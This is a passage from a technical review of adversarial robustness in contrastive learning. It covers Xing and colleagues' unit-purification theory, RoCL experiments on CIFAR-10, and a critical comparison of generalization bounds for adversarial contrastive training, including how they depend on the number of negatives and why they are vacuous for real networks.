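For the contrastive case, Xing and colleagues use a simpler loss than InfoNCE. The network classifies pairs of images as similar or dissimilar, and each type occurs half the time. The loss is $\ln(1+e^{-g})$ for a similar pair and $\ln(1+e^{g})$ for a dissimilar one, where $g$ is the inner product of the two output vectors. Images in a similar pair contain the same factors and differ only in noise, while those in a dissimilar pair have independently drawn factors. The attacker perturbs one image of the pair.

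The clean loss does not favor pure units, because the output layer can undo any mixing. For example, if one unit responds to $x_1$ and another to $x_1+x_2$, subtracting the first from the second recovers $x_2$, which gives the same outputs as two pure units. Xing and colleagues fix the output layer so that it always performs this unmixing and weights all factors equally. They justify this by showing that equal weights are best among linear encoders of a given overall scale. Every sufficiently varied set of mixed units then gives practically the same scores and clean loss as a pure set.

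Under attack, pure units do better than mixed ones. Suppose the threshold is still 0.3 and the two images are dissimilar, the first $(1,0)$ and the second $(0,1)$, so their score is 0. The attacker changes the first image to $(1,0.1)$. With pure units, the gate for $x_2$ stays closed and the score remains 0. With mixed units, both gates are open, at 1 and 1.1, and the output layer recovers $x_2=0.1$. The score rises to 0.1, so the network now rates the two images as slightly similar.

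If the second image is instead similar, $(1,0)$, the change has no effect on the score in either network, because the leaked 0.1 is paired with a zero in the other image. The attacker does better by weakening $x_1$, which works equally well against pure and mixed units. The main difference from the supervised case is therefore that only dissimilar pairs favour purity, rather than every attacked image.

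Xing and colleagues see the same pattern in a simulation with 1,000 factors, about 10 present at a time, and 10,000 hidden units. They set the weights by hand to control the mixing.

| Factors per unit | Clean loss, dissimilar pairs | Attacked loss, dissimilar pairs | Attacked loss, similar pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.829 | 0.0008 |
| 2 | 0.741 | 0.879 | 0.0008 |
| 5 | 0.741 | 0.912 | 0.0008 |
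| 10 | 0.742 | 0.987 | 0.0008 |

The attack adds 0.09 to the loss on dissimilar pairs when the units are pure and 0.25 when each unit mixes ten factors. The standard errors are about 0.02, so the overall trend is clear even if some individual steps are not.

The accompanying theorem predicts the direction of the effect better than its size. It uses a number $\alpha$ to measure mixing, or how strongly absent factors leak through gates that present factors have opened. For dissimilar pairs, the attack adds one term of order $\varepsilon s^{3/2}/d$, which does not depend on mixing, and another of order $\varepsilon\alpha^2\sqrt d$. The theorem requires $\alpha$ to be well below $1/\sqrt d$, so the second term can dominate only if $s^3$ is smaller than $d$. In the simulation, $s^3$ and $d$ are both 1,000, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the strong effect in the table.

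The theorem also assumes that a related leak, between two absent factors, scales like $\alpha^2$. In the simulation, the estimate of $\alpha$ grows tenfold as the number of factors per unit rises from one to ten, so under this assumption the leak should grow a hundredfold. It grows only 2.8-fold, although Xing and colleagues regard the simulation as confirming the assumption.

### What the classifier inherits

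Proposition 6.1 of Xing and colleagues carries purification over to the second phase. A developer freezes the hidden layer and fits a new output layer to clean, labelled data, which must consist of the same kind of factors under the same rotation $Q$. The labels can depend on the factors in a new way. Up to a small error term, and for suitably small $\varepsilon$:

1. Some hidden layer minimises the clean pretraining loss, supervised or contrastive, and yet the best clean classifier on it suffers an extra loss under attack far greater than $\varepsilon\sqrt s$.
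2. If a hidden layer minimises the attacked pretraining loss and all its units are pure, the extra loss of the best clean classifier is of order $\varepsilon\sqrt s$.

The proof is two sentences long because the argument about exposed weights doesn't use the original labels. Pure units expose only the weights of the factors present, whatever weights the new classifier assigns. In terms of the feature-shift bound, closed gates keep most coordinates of the feature vector fixed. That would explain why RoCL's encoder supports a robust classifier trained without adversarial examples.

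The first half concerns only one bad minimiser and doesn't establish whether clean training finds it or a better one. The second half assumes that the units are pure. In the supervised case, the earlier theorem nearly justifies this assumption, since it shows that almost all units become pure. The contrastive theorem compares the losses under attack of networks with different degrees of mixing, but it doesn't establish that the best of them has only pure units.

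The real-data experiments use a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with the code that Kim and colleagues wrote for RoCL and PGD at $\varepsilon=8/255$.

| Encoder training | Classifier training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, clean | Clean | 95.5% | 0.1% |
| Supervised, clean | Attacked | 47.7% | 10.9% |
| Supervised, attacked | Clean | 84.7% | 42.9% |
| Supervised, attacked | Attacked | 83.6% | 48.4% |
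| Contrastive, attacked | Clean | 83.1% | 39.3% |
| Contrastive, attacked | Attacked | 80.7% | 46.2% |

A classifier trained on clean examples inherits most of the available robustness from a robustly trained contrastive encoder. Training the classifier robustly as well adds seven points of robust accuracy. If the encoder had no robust training, robustly training the classifier yields 10.9% robust accuracy and halves the standard accuracy.

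Classifiers inherited much less robustness across datasets. A clean CIFAR-10 classifier had 18.5% robust accuracy with contrastive pretraining on CIFAR-100 and 15.0% with contrastive pretraining on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet. The supervised encoders did worse, at 10.8% and 13.1%, but they had only 200 epochs of adversarial training, against 1,200 for the contrastive ones. A new dataset may contain factors that the encoder never had to separate, a case the proposition's assumptions exclude. A drop this large isn't inevitable, since the CIFAR-100 encoder that Nern and colleagues tested, a larger network from a stronger training method, gave 42.2% on the same task.

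One result contradicts the rest. Liu and colleagues trained a model with RoCL, and a clean classifier on top of it had 1.4% accuracy under 10-step PGD, even though it only had to tell aeroplanes from cars. Kim and colleagues and Xing and colleagues both measured around 40% on all ten classes, so a fault in Liu and colleagues' setup seems more likely than a failure of the classifier to inherit robustness.

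None of these accuracies shows that purification is the cause. The direct evidence is pictures of the network's first-layer filters. After adversarial training the filters contain fewer colours, and in a version with larger filters, patterns of several parallel lines are reduced to one or two lines. These changes fit the theory, but they were judged by eye in one layer, and nobody counted how many factors each unit responds to.

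Wen and Li showed in 2021 that random augmentation purifies units in clean contrastive learning. Purity alone doesn't seem to be enough for robustness, since Xing and colleagues measured only 0.4% robust accuracy for ordinary contrastive encoders trained with the full set of augmentations. Removing crops and colour changes from adversarial contrastive training barely mattered, lowering robust accuracy from 39.3% to 38.9%. Xing and colleagues suggest that augmentation doesn't raise the units' thresholds, so an attack can activate units whose factors are absent from the input, and purity stops helping. On this account, robustness needs both pure units and high thresholds, but the experiments don't separate their effects.

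### What the sparse model leaves out

The advantage of pure units over mixed ones depends mostly on sparsity. If every factor were present in every image, all the gates would be open and pure units would expose as many weights as mixed ones. Xing and colleagues acknowledge this and leave the question of how well sparse coding matches real images to future research. The assumption that factors are independent is just as idealised, since photographs with wheels tend to have windows too. This assumption also means the model has no classes of similar images, so false negatives can't occur in it.

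The network analyzed is shallow. Xing and colleagues argue that a deep network is robust whenever its first layer is pure, but they don't prove it, and later layers could amplify the part of the attack that gets through the open gates. In a ResNet-18, factors such as wheels would also hardly appear in the first layer, because its filters cover only a few pixels at a time.

The theorems describe networks with nearly minimal loss but don't show whether gradient descent finds such networks. The output layer doesn't learn freely during pretraining, and in the contrastive case a formula ties it to the hidden layer. Allen-Zhu and Li did analyse the course of training, but only for training with labels.

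The main proofs assume a weaker attack than the experiments use. They limit the Euclidean length of the perturbation, while the experiments limit the change to each pixel. For pixel-wise attacks, the advantage of pure units depends on the rotation $Q$, and for a general $Q$ the argument in the appendix is only that units with a few factors are more robust than densely mixed ones. The proofs also require the perturbation to be too small to open or close any gate, which limits it to order $1/(\ln d\,\sqrt{ms})$. With the simulation's 1,000 factors, 10 present and 10 per unit, that limit is about 0.014 if the unspecified constant is 1, which is less than a twentieth of the smallest size a present factor can have.

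## How much unlabelled data robust contrastive training needs

The sampling term $G_n$ in the mean-classifier theorem bounds the generalization gap, the difference between an encoder's risk on the whole distribution and its average loss on the $n$ training tuples. A bound on this gap therefore shows how many tuples robust training needs.

For a single encoder fixed in advance, the gap is easy to bound, because the average of $n$ independent losses usually lies within about $1/\sqrt n$ of its expected value. But training uses the tuples to select the encoder, and may produce one that does well on them by chance. The bound must therefore hold for every encoder in the family $\mathcal F$ at once, and it gets looser as the family becomes more flexible.

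### Rademacher complexity

One way to measure flexibility is to ask how well the family can fit noise. Toss a coin for each training tuple $z_j$ to get a sign $\sigma_j$ of $+1$ or $-1$, and look for the encoder whose losses $g_f(z_j)$ best match the signs. The average score over all coin tosses is the Rademacher complexity,

$$
\mathfrak R_n=\mathbb E_\sigma\Big[\sup_{f\in\mathcal F}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^n\sigma_j\,g_f(z_j)\Big].
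$$

Suppose two encoders have losses $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ on two tuples. The higher-scoring encoder scores 0.5 for the signs $(+,+)$, $(+,-)$ and $(-,+)$, and both score $-0.5$ for $(-,-)$, so the complexity is the average, 0.25. A family with one encoder would have a complexity of 0, and a family that could produce every combination of zeros and ones would have a complexity of 0.5.

If all losses lie between 0 and $B$, then with 95% probability every encoder in the family has a gap of at most $2\mathfrak R_n+4.1B/\sqrt n$. The coin tosses come from imagining a second sample of $n$ tuples that stands in for the whole distribution. The gap is roughly the difference between the average losses on the two samples. Swapping the $j$th tuples of the two samples flips the sign of their contribution to this difference without changing its probability distribution, so a coin toss can decide each swap.

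Zou and Liu explain why every bound of this kind needs a limit on the weights. Without it, a neural network can fit almost any pattern of signs, so its complexity stays near the maximum and the bound is useless.

### Covering numbers

A family of encoders is usually infinite, but many of its members behave almost identically. A cover at scale $\mu$ is a finite set of loss functions such that, for every encoder in the family, some function in the set matches the encoder's losses on the training tuples to within $\mu$. The covering number $N(\mu)$ is the size of the smallest such cover.

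Finite sets are easy to handle. For $J$ functions with values between $-1$ and 1, the Rademacher complexity is at most $\sqrt{2\ln J/n}$. Replacing each encoder by the nearest member of a cover costs at most $\mu$, so

$$
\mathfrak R_n\le\mu+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln N(\mu)}{n}} .
$$

If one parameter ranges from $-1$ to 1 and the losses change by no more than the parameter does, ten values are enough to cover the family at a scale of 0.1. A grid for $P$ parameters has $10^P$ points. The natural logarithm of that number is about $2.3P$, so the second term is about $\sqrt{4.6P/n}$, and the number of tuples must grow in proportion to the number of parameters to keep this term constant. Dudley's entropy integral refines this bound by adding up the contributions of covers at every scale instead of using a single scale.

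### What the inner maximum changes

Covers are sometimes unnecessary when there is no attack. If the losses are linear in the weights, the best match to a set of random signs has a simple formula, and the complexity depends only on the norms of the weight vector and the inputs. This formula no longer applies under attack, because the worst perturbation depends on the encoder.

For a linear encoder $f(x)=Wx$ and one negative, write $\Delta=x^+-x^-$. The margin is $x^\top W^\top W\Delta$, and an attacker who can change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ lowers it to

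$$
x^\top W^\top W\Delta-\varepsilon\,\|W^\top W\Delta\|_1 ,
$$

where $\|\cdot\|_1$ is the sum of absolute values. A linear classifier with labels also pays a penalty, $\varepsilon\|w\|_1$, but this is the same for every image, so random signs mostly cancel it. In the contrastive case the penalty changes from tuple to tuple and depends on the weights through an absolute value, which gives the family an extra way to fit noise.

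Zou and Liu first replace the maximum over the attacker's perturbations with a minimum. The loss falls as the margin rises, so the attacker's highest loss is the loss at the lowest margin. A standard inequality then lets them drop the loss function, because passing the margins through a function with slope at most 1 cannot raise the Rademacher complexity. They use a cover for the remaining family of lowest margins. This works because if two encoders' margins differ by at most $\mu$ at every permitted perturbation, their lowest margins also differ by at most $\mu$.

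The first step works only when there is one margin. With several negatives, the perturbation that brings an anchor closest to one of them may leave it far from the others, so there may be no single perturbation that minimises every margin.

### Linear and deep encoders under attack

Zou and Liu's Theorem 22 covers linear encoders. Let $d$ be the number of values in an input, $w$ the limit on the norm of $W$, $X_2$ the largest Euclidean length of an input and $X_1$ the largest sum of its absolute values. For a pixel-wise attack, with the Euclidean version of the norm on $W$, the theorem gives

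$$
\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac{d\,w^2\,\big(X_2^2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,X_1\big)}{\sqrt n} .
$$

The sign $\lesssim$ omits a constant and the $B/\sqrt n$ term. The general theorem allows other norms for the attack and the weights, but this adds further powers of $d$.

One would expect a cover to give the factor $d$ at the front, because the margin depends on $W$ only through the $d^2$ entries of $W^\top W$, and covering $d^2$ numbers contributes $\sqrt{d^2}$. The number of features does not appear because it does not change the number of entries in $W^\top W$. The attack adds the second term in the brackets. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, both $X_2^2$ and $X_1$ can be as large as $d$, and the attack term is then $\varepsilon\sqrt d$ times the clean one. For CIFAR-10, where $d$ is 3,072, this ratio is 1.7 at $\varepsilon=8/255$. The ratio grows with resolution, so larger images need more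 data at the same $\varepsilon$.

Theorem 24 covers fully connected networks with $L$ layers and $P$ weights. Layer $l$ has a Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of its squared weights, of at most $a_l$, and $A$ is the product of these limits. For a pixel-wise attack on inputs between 0 and 1, and ordinary activation functions such as ReLU, the theorem gives

$$
\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;A^2\,d\,(1+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{LP}{n}} .
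$$

Halving the gap requires four times as many tuples. Doubling the number of weights at a fixed depth requires twice as many, and doubling the norm limit of a single layer requires 16 times as many. The product $A$ is squared because the loss multiplies one feature vector by another, and every layer can stretch both vectors. If the limit is instead on the perturbation's Euclidean length, $X_2(X_2+\varepsilon)$ replaces $d(1+\varepsilon)$.

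The bound depends only weakly on $\varepsilon$ and is just 3% larger at $8/255$ than at zero. That doesn't mean robust training needs only slightly more data, since both values are upper bounds and the one at zero may be far too high. For supervised learning, Zou and Liu cite a result by Schmidt and colleagues that robust training needs more data, and proofs by two other groups that attacks strictly increase the Rademacher complexity.

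Theorem 26 replaces the Frobenius norm by the $(1,\infty)$ norm, the largest sum of absolute weights going into any one unit. If this is at most $c_l$ in layer $l$, which has $h_l$ units, the bound for the same pixel-wise attack is

$$
\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\Big(\prod_{l=1}^L h_l\,c_l^2\Big)\,d\,(1+\varepsilon)\,\sqrt{\frac{LP}{n}} .
$$

The widths are multiplied together, so three layers of 100 units contribute a factor of a million. The theorem is also redundant, because apart from constants it never improves on Theorem 24. If the absolute weights of each unit in a layer of $h_l$ units sum to at most $c_l$, the layer's Frobenius norm is at most $\sqrt{h_l}\,c_l$. Putting this into Theorem 24 gives exactly the expression above, and for an attack of limited Euclidean length it gives an expression a factor of $\sqrt d$ smaller.

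### The penalty for more negatives

All three theorems assume one negative per anchor. Adding negatives raises a difficulty that already appears in Arora and colleagues' original analysis of clean training, where the gap grows like $k/\sqrt n$.

One factor of $\sqrt k$ in this penalty comes from measuring changes in the margins by Euclidean length. If each of $k$ margins changes by 0.1, the vector of margins changes by $0.1\sqrt k$, which is 1.6 for 256 negatives. The other factor of $\sqrt k$ comes from the $k$ extra feature vectors in every tuple, each with its own random signs. The sum of about $nk$ signs grows like $\sqrt{nk}$, which becomes $\sqrt{k/n}$ after division by $n$. Multiplying this by the first $\sqrt k$ gives $k/\sqrt n$.

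Lei, Yang and colleagues (2023) object in *Generalization Analysis for Contrastive Representation Learning* that a bound linear in $k$, the number of negatives, conflicts with practice, where large numbers of negatives help. Their example is an image encoder trained with 65,536 negatives. The bound would require at least $65{,}536^2$ tuples per feature, or about 550 billion tuples for 128 features.

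They remove most of the penalty by using a property of the loss. The logistic loss with natural logarithms changes by a weighted sum of the changes in its margins, and the weights are probabilities that add up to less than 1. If no margin changes by more than 0.1, the loss therefore changes by at most 0.1, whether there are two negatives or 65,536. The loss is then said to be Lipschitz in the maximum norm, with constant 1. (A temperature $t$ raises the constant to $1/t$.)

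So approximating each margin well separately is enough to approximate the loss well. Lei and colleagues split each tuple into $k$ triples, each with the anchor, the positive and one negative, and approximate the margins on all $nk$ triples. More triples make the cover larger but reduce the complexity per triple, and these effects cancel up to logarithmic factors, so the gap scales as $\log k/\sqrt n$. For losses that satisfy only the Euclidean condition, another of their theorems still lowers the penalty from $k$ to $\sqrt k$.

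### Covering the perturbations

Wen and colleagues extend this argument to attacked anchors. They list Zou and Liu's bound as growing linearly in $k$, although Zou and Liu's theorems contain no $k$. Their own bound is logarithmic in $k$, which they present as an improvement. They assume that the loss is bounded and Lipschitz in the maximum norm, that features have bounded length, and that a perturbation of size $r$ changes any margin by at most a constant times $r$. The proof has three steps.

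1. Choose a finite set of perturbations such that every permitted perturbation is close to one of them. Let $J$ be the size of the set.
2. Replace each training tuple by $kJ$ attacked triples, one for every combination of a negative and a perturbation from the set. Two tuples with three negatives and four perturbations become 24 triples.
3. Cover the family of margins on these $nkJ$ triples.

An encoder that matches a member of the cover on all the triples also nearly matches it at perturbations outside the finite set, because the nearest perturbation in the set gives nearly the same margin. This step uses half of the permitted error, and the cover uses the other half. The margins are accurate at every perturbation, so the loss and its maximum are accurate too. Unlike Zou and Liu's first step, this argument works with any number of negatives, because it doesn't require one perturbation to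 be the worst for all of them.

The complexity on $nkJ$ triples typically shrinks like $1/\sqrt{nkJ}$, and the theorem multiplies it by $\sqrt{kJ}$. The result is a gap of order

$$
\frac{\log(nkJ)}{\sqrt n}=\frac{\log n+\log k+\log J}{\sqrt n},
$$

with a further logarithm of $n$ that this expression leaves out. For deep networks with limited Frobenius norms, there is an additional factor of $\sqrt L\,A^2d(1+\varepsilon)$ for a pixel-wise attack on inputs between 0 and 1, the same as in Zou and Liu's Theorem 24.

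Ghanooni and colleagues published another logarithmic bound for adversarial contrastive training in the same year. Their results also rely on the Lipschitz continuity of the loss, and cover linear and nonlinear encoders, including deep networks. Three of the five researchers, Mustafa, Lei and Kloft, wrote the 2022 analysis of supervised adversarial training whose covering argument Wen and colleagues adapt. Because the two results draw on overlapping earlier work, their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be from unrelated groups.

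### What the cover costs

The number of perturbations $J$ is enormous. On a line, two points are enough to bring every perturbation within half the maximum size. In a plane a grid needs four points, and in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image it needs $2^{3072}$, a number with 925 digits. For Wen and colleagues' deep networks under a pixel-wise attack, the full expression is

$$
J=\big(12\,n\,A^2\,X_2\,\sqrt d\,\varepsilon\big)^{d} ,
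$$

if the loss has Lipschitz constant 1. Taking the logarithm brings the exponent down, so $\log J$ is $d$ times another logarithm. With 50,000 tuples, pixel values up to 1, $\varepsilon=8/255$ and $A=1$, it is about 55,000. By comparison, $\log k$ is 5.5 for 256 negatives. The number of negatives has practically no effect on this bound, but only because the dimension of the image dominates it.

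The two bounds for deep networks have the same leading factor, so the comparison is between Zou and Liu's $\sqrt P$ and Wen and colleagues' $\log(nkJ)$. For a network with 11 million weights, $\sqrt P$ is about 3,300, and with one negative Zou and Liu's older bound is roughly 17 times smaller, ignoring constants, which neither theorem states in full. The logarithm becomes smaller only above three billion weights. If the older bound did grow linearly in $k$, the newer one would become smaller at about 17 negatives.

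Wen and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce the dependence on dimension. Matching the limit on the first layer's weights to the attack removes the $\sqrt d$ that multiplies $\varepsilon$ outside the logarithm, though $\log J$ still contains $d$. Projecting the inputs into a lower-dimensional space reduces $d$ in both places, but this helps only if the attacker must also work in that space or if the projection removes most of an attack's effect.

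### The fast rate

With a low enough training loss, the gap can shrink like $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, because a non-negative loss that is close to zero on average cannot vary much. Event frequencies behave in the same way. If an event has a probability of one in four, its frequency in 10,000 trials has a typical error of 0.004. If the probability is one in 10,000, the typical error is only 0.0001.

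The logistic loss also becomes flat as it approaches zero. With one negative, its slope is about 0.01 when the loss is 0.01, so small errors in the margin hardly matter. Lei and colleagues use this property, called self-bounding Lipschitz continuity, to prove a fast rate for clean training. Wen and colleagues assume a version that takes the maximum over perturbations, and count only those encoders whose attacked training loss is already small. If $\hat R$ is the attacked training loss, their bound has the form

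$$
\text{gap}\;\lesssim\;\frac1n+\sqrt{\frac{\hat R}{n}} ,
$$

where $\lesssim$ now hides logarithms and the limits on the loss and the features.

With 10,000 tuples and a training loss of 0.25, the second term is 0.005, fifty times the first. The two terms are equal when the training loss is 0.0001, which is $1/n$. To get the full benefit, the training loss must therefore fall in proportion to $1/n$ as the dataset grows.

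Contrastive losses do not easily get that low. With features of length 1, a temperature of 0.5 and 256 negatives, the margins divided by the temperature cannot exceed 4, so the loss is at least $\ln(1+256e^{-4})=1.74$. Longer features lower this minimum, but the first term of the bound grows with the fourth power of their length. False negatives also limit how low the loss can go. With one negative and ten equally common classes, they keep the risk on the whole distribution at 0.1 or more in base-2 units. An encoder with zero training loss would therefore have a gap of at least 0.1, however many tuples there were. For a family with fixed limits, the fast-rate bound rules out a gap that large once there is enough data, so zero training loss is then impossible.

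An attack makes the condition harder to meet. If an anchor and its negative differ by less than $\varepsilon$ in every pixel, the attacker can turn the anchor into the negative. For features of equal length, the margin is then zero or less, so the loss is at least $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. If one tuple in a hundred is like this, the training loss is at least 0.007 for every encoder. The strong augmentation that Luo and colleagues studied can produce such pairs.

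The hidden logarithms also matter more than usual. The $1/n$ term is essentially the square of the coefficient in the slower bound, so $\log J$ presumably enters it squared, which would make the fast rate closer to $d^2/n$.

### Clean training without the penalty

For clean training, two later analyses improve the bounds by more than a logarithmic factor. *Generalization Analysis for Deep Contrastive Representation Learning* (Nong, Ledent and colleagues, 2024) focuses on deep networks, for which Lei and colleagues' bound contains the product of the layers' Frobenius norms. Three of its four theorems use spectral norms instead. A layer's spectral norm is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, and it may be much smaller than the Frobenius norm. For example, a layer that rotates a vector of 100 numbers has a spectral norm of 1 and a Frobenius norm of 10. In a network with ten such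 layers, the part of the bound that depends on the weights, depth and number of features falls from about $3\times10^{11}$ to about 3,200, ignoring logarithmic factors.

The bounds in these three theorems still contain $\log k$. The fourth bound is based on the parameter count and does not contain $k$. It grows only with the size of the network, as $\sqrt{P/n}$ times a logarithm that includes the weight norms. All four theorems assume that negatives come from other classes, so they do not cover false negatives.

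Parameter counting avoids $k$ because two networks with nearly equal weights have nearly equal features on every input with bounded pixel values. All their margins are then nearly equal too, and by the maximum-norm property their losses are as well. The cover can therefore be built without listing the triples, and its size doesn't depend on how many there are.

The same reasoning should work under attack. If two sets of weights give nearly equal features for every input, they also do so for every perturbed input, so their worst-case losses are nearly equal too. A cover of the weights therefore handles both the attack and the negatives, without Zou and Liu's restriction to one margin or a list of perturbations. The resulting bound would grow like $\sqrt{P/n}$, up to logarithms and weight norms, with neither $k$ nor $\log J$. On this argument, the linear penalty in $k$ comes from combining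 many negatives with the Euclidean condition on the loss, and is not inherent to robust contrastive learning or even to Zou and Liu's method.

### When more negatives reduce the gap

Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, obtain bounds that shrink as $k$ grows, partly by changing the definition of the gap. Earlier analyses compare the training loss with the expected loss for the same number of negatives. Li and colleagues compare it with the loss an encoder would have if every anchor were contrasted with the entire population of negatives. As in the augmentation-overlap theorem, their loss averages the exponential terms and leaves the positive out of the denominator.

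The gap now has an extra part, because a small sample of negatives gives a biased estimate of the loss. Suppose half of all negatives contribute an exponential term of 1 and the other half a term of 9. The population average is 5, so the true loss is $\ln5=1.61$. With one sampled negative, the loss is equally likely to be 0 or $\ln9$, which averages 1.10. With two, the average is 1.35, and with 256 it is about 0.001 below the true loss. The shortfall shrinks like $1/k$ once the number of negatives $k$ is large.

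If labels ensure that all negatives are true and each anchor has its own independent negatives, the total gap is of order

$$
\frac1k+\frac1{\sqrt n} .
$$

If all the anchors share one set of $k$ unlabelled negatives, the first term becomes $1/\sqrt k$, because an unusual set affects every anchor in the same way. Extra negatives stop helping when the second term dominates, which happens at about $\sqrt n$ negatives (224 for 50,000 anchors) if each anchor has its own set, and at about $n$ if they share one. In experiments with CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, the saturation point was between these two values and closer to $n$.

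In Li and colleagues' theorem, the constant multiplying $1/k$ is nearly nine million when similarities lie between $-1$ and 1 and the temperature is 0.5. The theorem therefore explains why more negatives can help, but not why a few hundred are often enough.

These analyses cover only clean training, and the $1/k$ rate probably doesn't hold under attack. For a fixed anchor, the average over $k$ sampled negatives is sometimes too high and sometimes too low, and these errors mostly cancel, leaving a small bias. An attacker who sees the sampled negatives can choose the perturbation that gives the highest loss on them, so the errors no longer cancel. Their typical size is $1/\sqrt k$, so a more plausible rate under attack is $1/\sqrt k$ multiplied by a factor that depends on the number of available perturbations.

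### The bounds side by side

The table leaves out constants and most logarithms. In the fourth column, $q$ is the number of features. The last column shows how the bound changes from one negative to 256, for 50,000 tuples and, where it matters, CIFAR-10 images. All the analyses assume independent training tuples, but Li and colleagues also allow anchors to share negatives.

| Analysis | Training | Main assumptions | Growth of the gap | From $k=1$ to $k=256$ |
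|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and colleagues | Clean | Loss Lipschitz in Euclidean norm | $k\sqrt{q/n}$ | 256 times larger |
| Lei and colleagues | Clean | Loss Lipschitz in maximum norm | $\sqrt{q/n}\,\log(nk)$ | 1.3 times larger |
| Nong and colleagues, parameter count | Clean | As above, deep network, no false negatives | $\sqrt{P/n}$ | Unchanged |
| Li and colleagues, labelled | Clean | Deep network, separate negatives for each anchor | $1/k+1/\sqrt n$ | First term 256 times smaller |
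| Li and colleagues, unlabelled | Clean | Deep network, shared negatives | $1/\sqrt k+1/\sqrt n$ | First term 16 times smaller |
| Zou and Liu, linear | Attacked | One negative | $dw^2(X_2^2+\varepsilon\sqrt d\,X_1)/\sqrt n$ | Not covered |
| Zou and Liu, Frobenius | Attacked | One negative, deep network | $A^2d(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt{LP/n}$ | Not covered |
| Zou and Liu, $(1,\infty)$ | Attacked | One negative, deep network | $\prod_l h_lc_l^2\;d(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt{LP/n}$ | Not covered |
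| Wen and colleagues | Attacked | Loss Lipschitz in maximum norm, margins Lipschitz in the perturbation | $\log(nkJ)/\sqrt n$, with $\log J$ proportional to $d$ | 1.0001 times larger |
| Wen and colleagues, fast rate | Attacked | As above, self-bounding loss, no attacked training loss | $1/n$ | Logarithmic |
| Ghanooni and colleagues | Attacked | Lipschitz loss | Logarithmic in $k$ | Logarithmic |

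The differences are larger when expressed as data. Because the gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$, offsetting a bound that is 256 times larger takes 65,536 times as many tuples. A penalty of $\sqrt k$ would take 256 times as many, and Lei and colleagues' logarithm about 1.7 times as many. Moving from a linear to a logarithmic dependence therefore removes almost the whole penalty, and removing the logarithm as well would reduce the data needed by less than half. Under attack, it matters more whether the bound has to grow with the dimension of the image, the number of weights, or both.

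## Whether the bounds say anything about real networks

The number of weights in a network and the dimension of an image both contribute large factors to the bounds at ordinary dataset sizes. With 50,000 tuples and 11 million weights, the factor $\sqrt{P/n}$ in Zou and Liu's bound is 14.8, before accounting for depth, norms or the attack. In Wen and colleagues' bound, the dimension of a CIFAR-10 image contributes a similar factor, $3{,}072/\sqrt{50{,}000}$, or 13.7.

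A bound is vacuous if it is no better than what was already known. For example, a guarantee that a classifier gets at most 300% of images wrong is vacuous because it holds for every classifier. In the mean-classifier theorem, the threshold is 1, the robust risk of an encoder that maps every image to the same vector. The theorem's bound is therefore vacuous unless the contrastive risk and the bound on the gap add up to less than 1.

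### Why smaller weights do not help

Zou and Liu's bound for deep networks is proportional to $A^2$, where $A$ is the product of the layers' norm limits. Keeping the weights small lowers the bound, but it also makes the features short, and an encoder with short features can't get a low contrastive loss.

Suppose pixel values lie between 0 and 1. The inner product of two features is then at most $s=A^2d$, and a margin is at most $2s$. The logistic loss lies above its tangent at zero, so it is at least $1-1.44s$. Ignoring constants and the small factor $1+\varepsilon$, the bound on the gap is $s\sqrt{LP/n}$. The sum is therefore at least

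$$
1+s\Big(\sqrt{\tfrac{LP}{n}}-1.44\Big),
$$

which is below 1 only if $n$ is larger than about $0.48\,LP$. Below that number of tuples the guarantee is vacuous for every choice of norms.

Wen and colleagues' experiments used a five-layer network with 1,024, 512, 256, 128 and 64 units. On CIFAR-10 it has 3.8 million weights, so it would need at least 9 million tuples. A network with 18 layers and 11 million weights would need about 95 million. Zou and Liu's constant in the proof of the $(1,\infty)$ version is $64\sqrt2$, or about 91. A constant of that size in the Frobenius version would raise the requirement more than 8,000-fold.

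With realistic weights, the bounds are absurdly large. Under a standard random initialisation, a layer's squared Frobenius norm is about twice its number of units, so $A^2$ for the five-layer network is about $3.5\times10^{13}$. With 50,000 tuples, the bound on the gap is about $2\times10^{18}$. Wen and colleagues' bound for the same network and one negative is nearly 80 times larger.

### What a vacuous bound can still be good for

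A bound that is far too large may still show correctly how the gap varies with other quantities. If the true gap grew in proportion to the norms, for example, penalising the norms would reduce it, whatever the constant of proportionality. Both papers use their theorems this way, and it is a reasonable way to find things to try.

But the shape may also be an artifact of the proof, as the linear penalty for negatives was, and so may the dependence on $P$. In the supervised experiments of *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, the WideResNet-28-10 was more robust than the ResNet-18, although it has about three times as many weights. Robust accuracy isn't the generalization gap, but the result shows that minimising the bound would be a poor way to choose a network.

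To test a bound, an experiment has to vary a quantity in the theorem and check that the gap changes as predicted. Finding gaps below the bound is not enough, because that is nearly certain when the bound is $10^{18}$.

### Zou and Liu's norm penalty

Zou and Liu trained a small network, with two convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They added $\lambda$ times the sum of the layers' Frobenius norms to the attacked contrastive loss and measured the accuracy of the mean classifier. The attacks were weaker than the usual $8/255$, or 0.031. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10:

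| Attack | $\varepsilon$ | $\lambda=0$ | $\lambda=0.002$ | $\lambda=0.05$ | $\lambda=0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.01 | 67.67% | 69.25% | 68.59% | 67.65% |
| PGD | 0.02 | 46.71% | 48.17% | 48.17% | 48.16% |
| FGSM | 0.01 | 67.28% | 68.79% | 68.80% | 68.80% |
| FGSM | 0.02 | 45.93% | 45.94% | 45.92% | 55.64% |

The first row looks like the effect of an ordinary regulariser, with a small penalty raising accuracy by 1.6 points and a large one cancelling the gain. The other rows are harder to explain. In the second and third, adding the smallest penalty raises accuracy by about 1.5 points, but a hundredfold increase in the penalty changes it by only 0.01. In the last row, accuracy stays flat as the penalty grows, then jumps by almost ten points. Each entry is a single figure without a measure of spread, so differences between training runs could account for much of this pattern.

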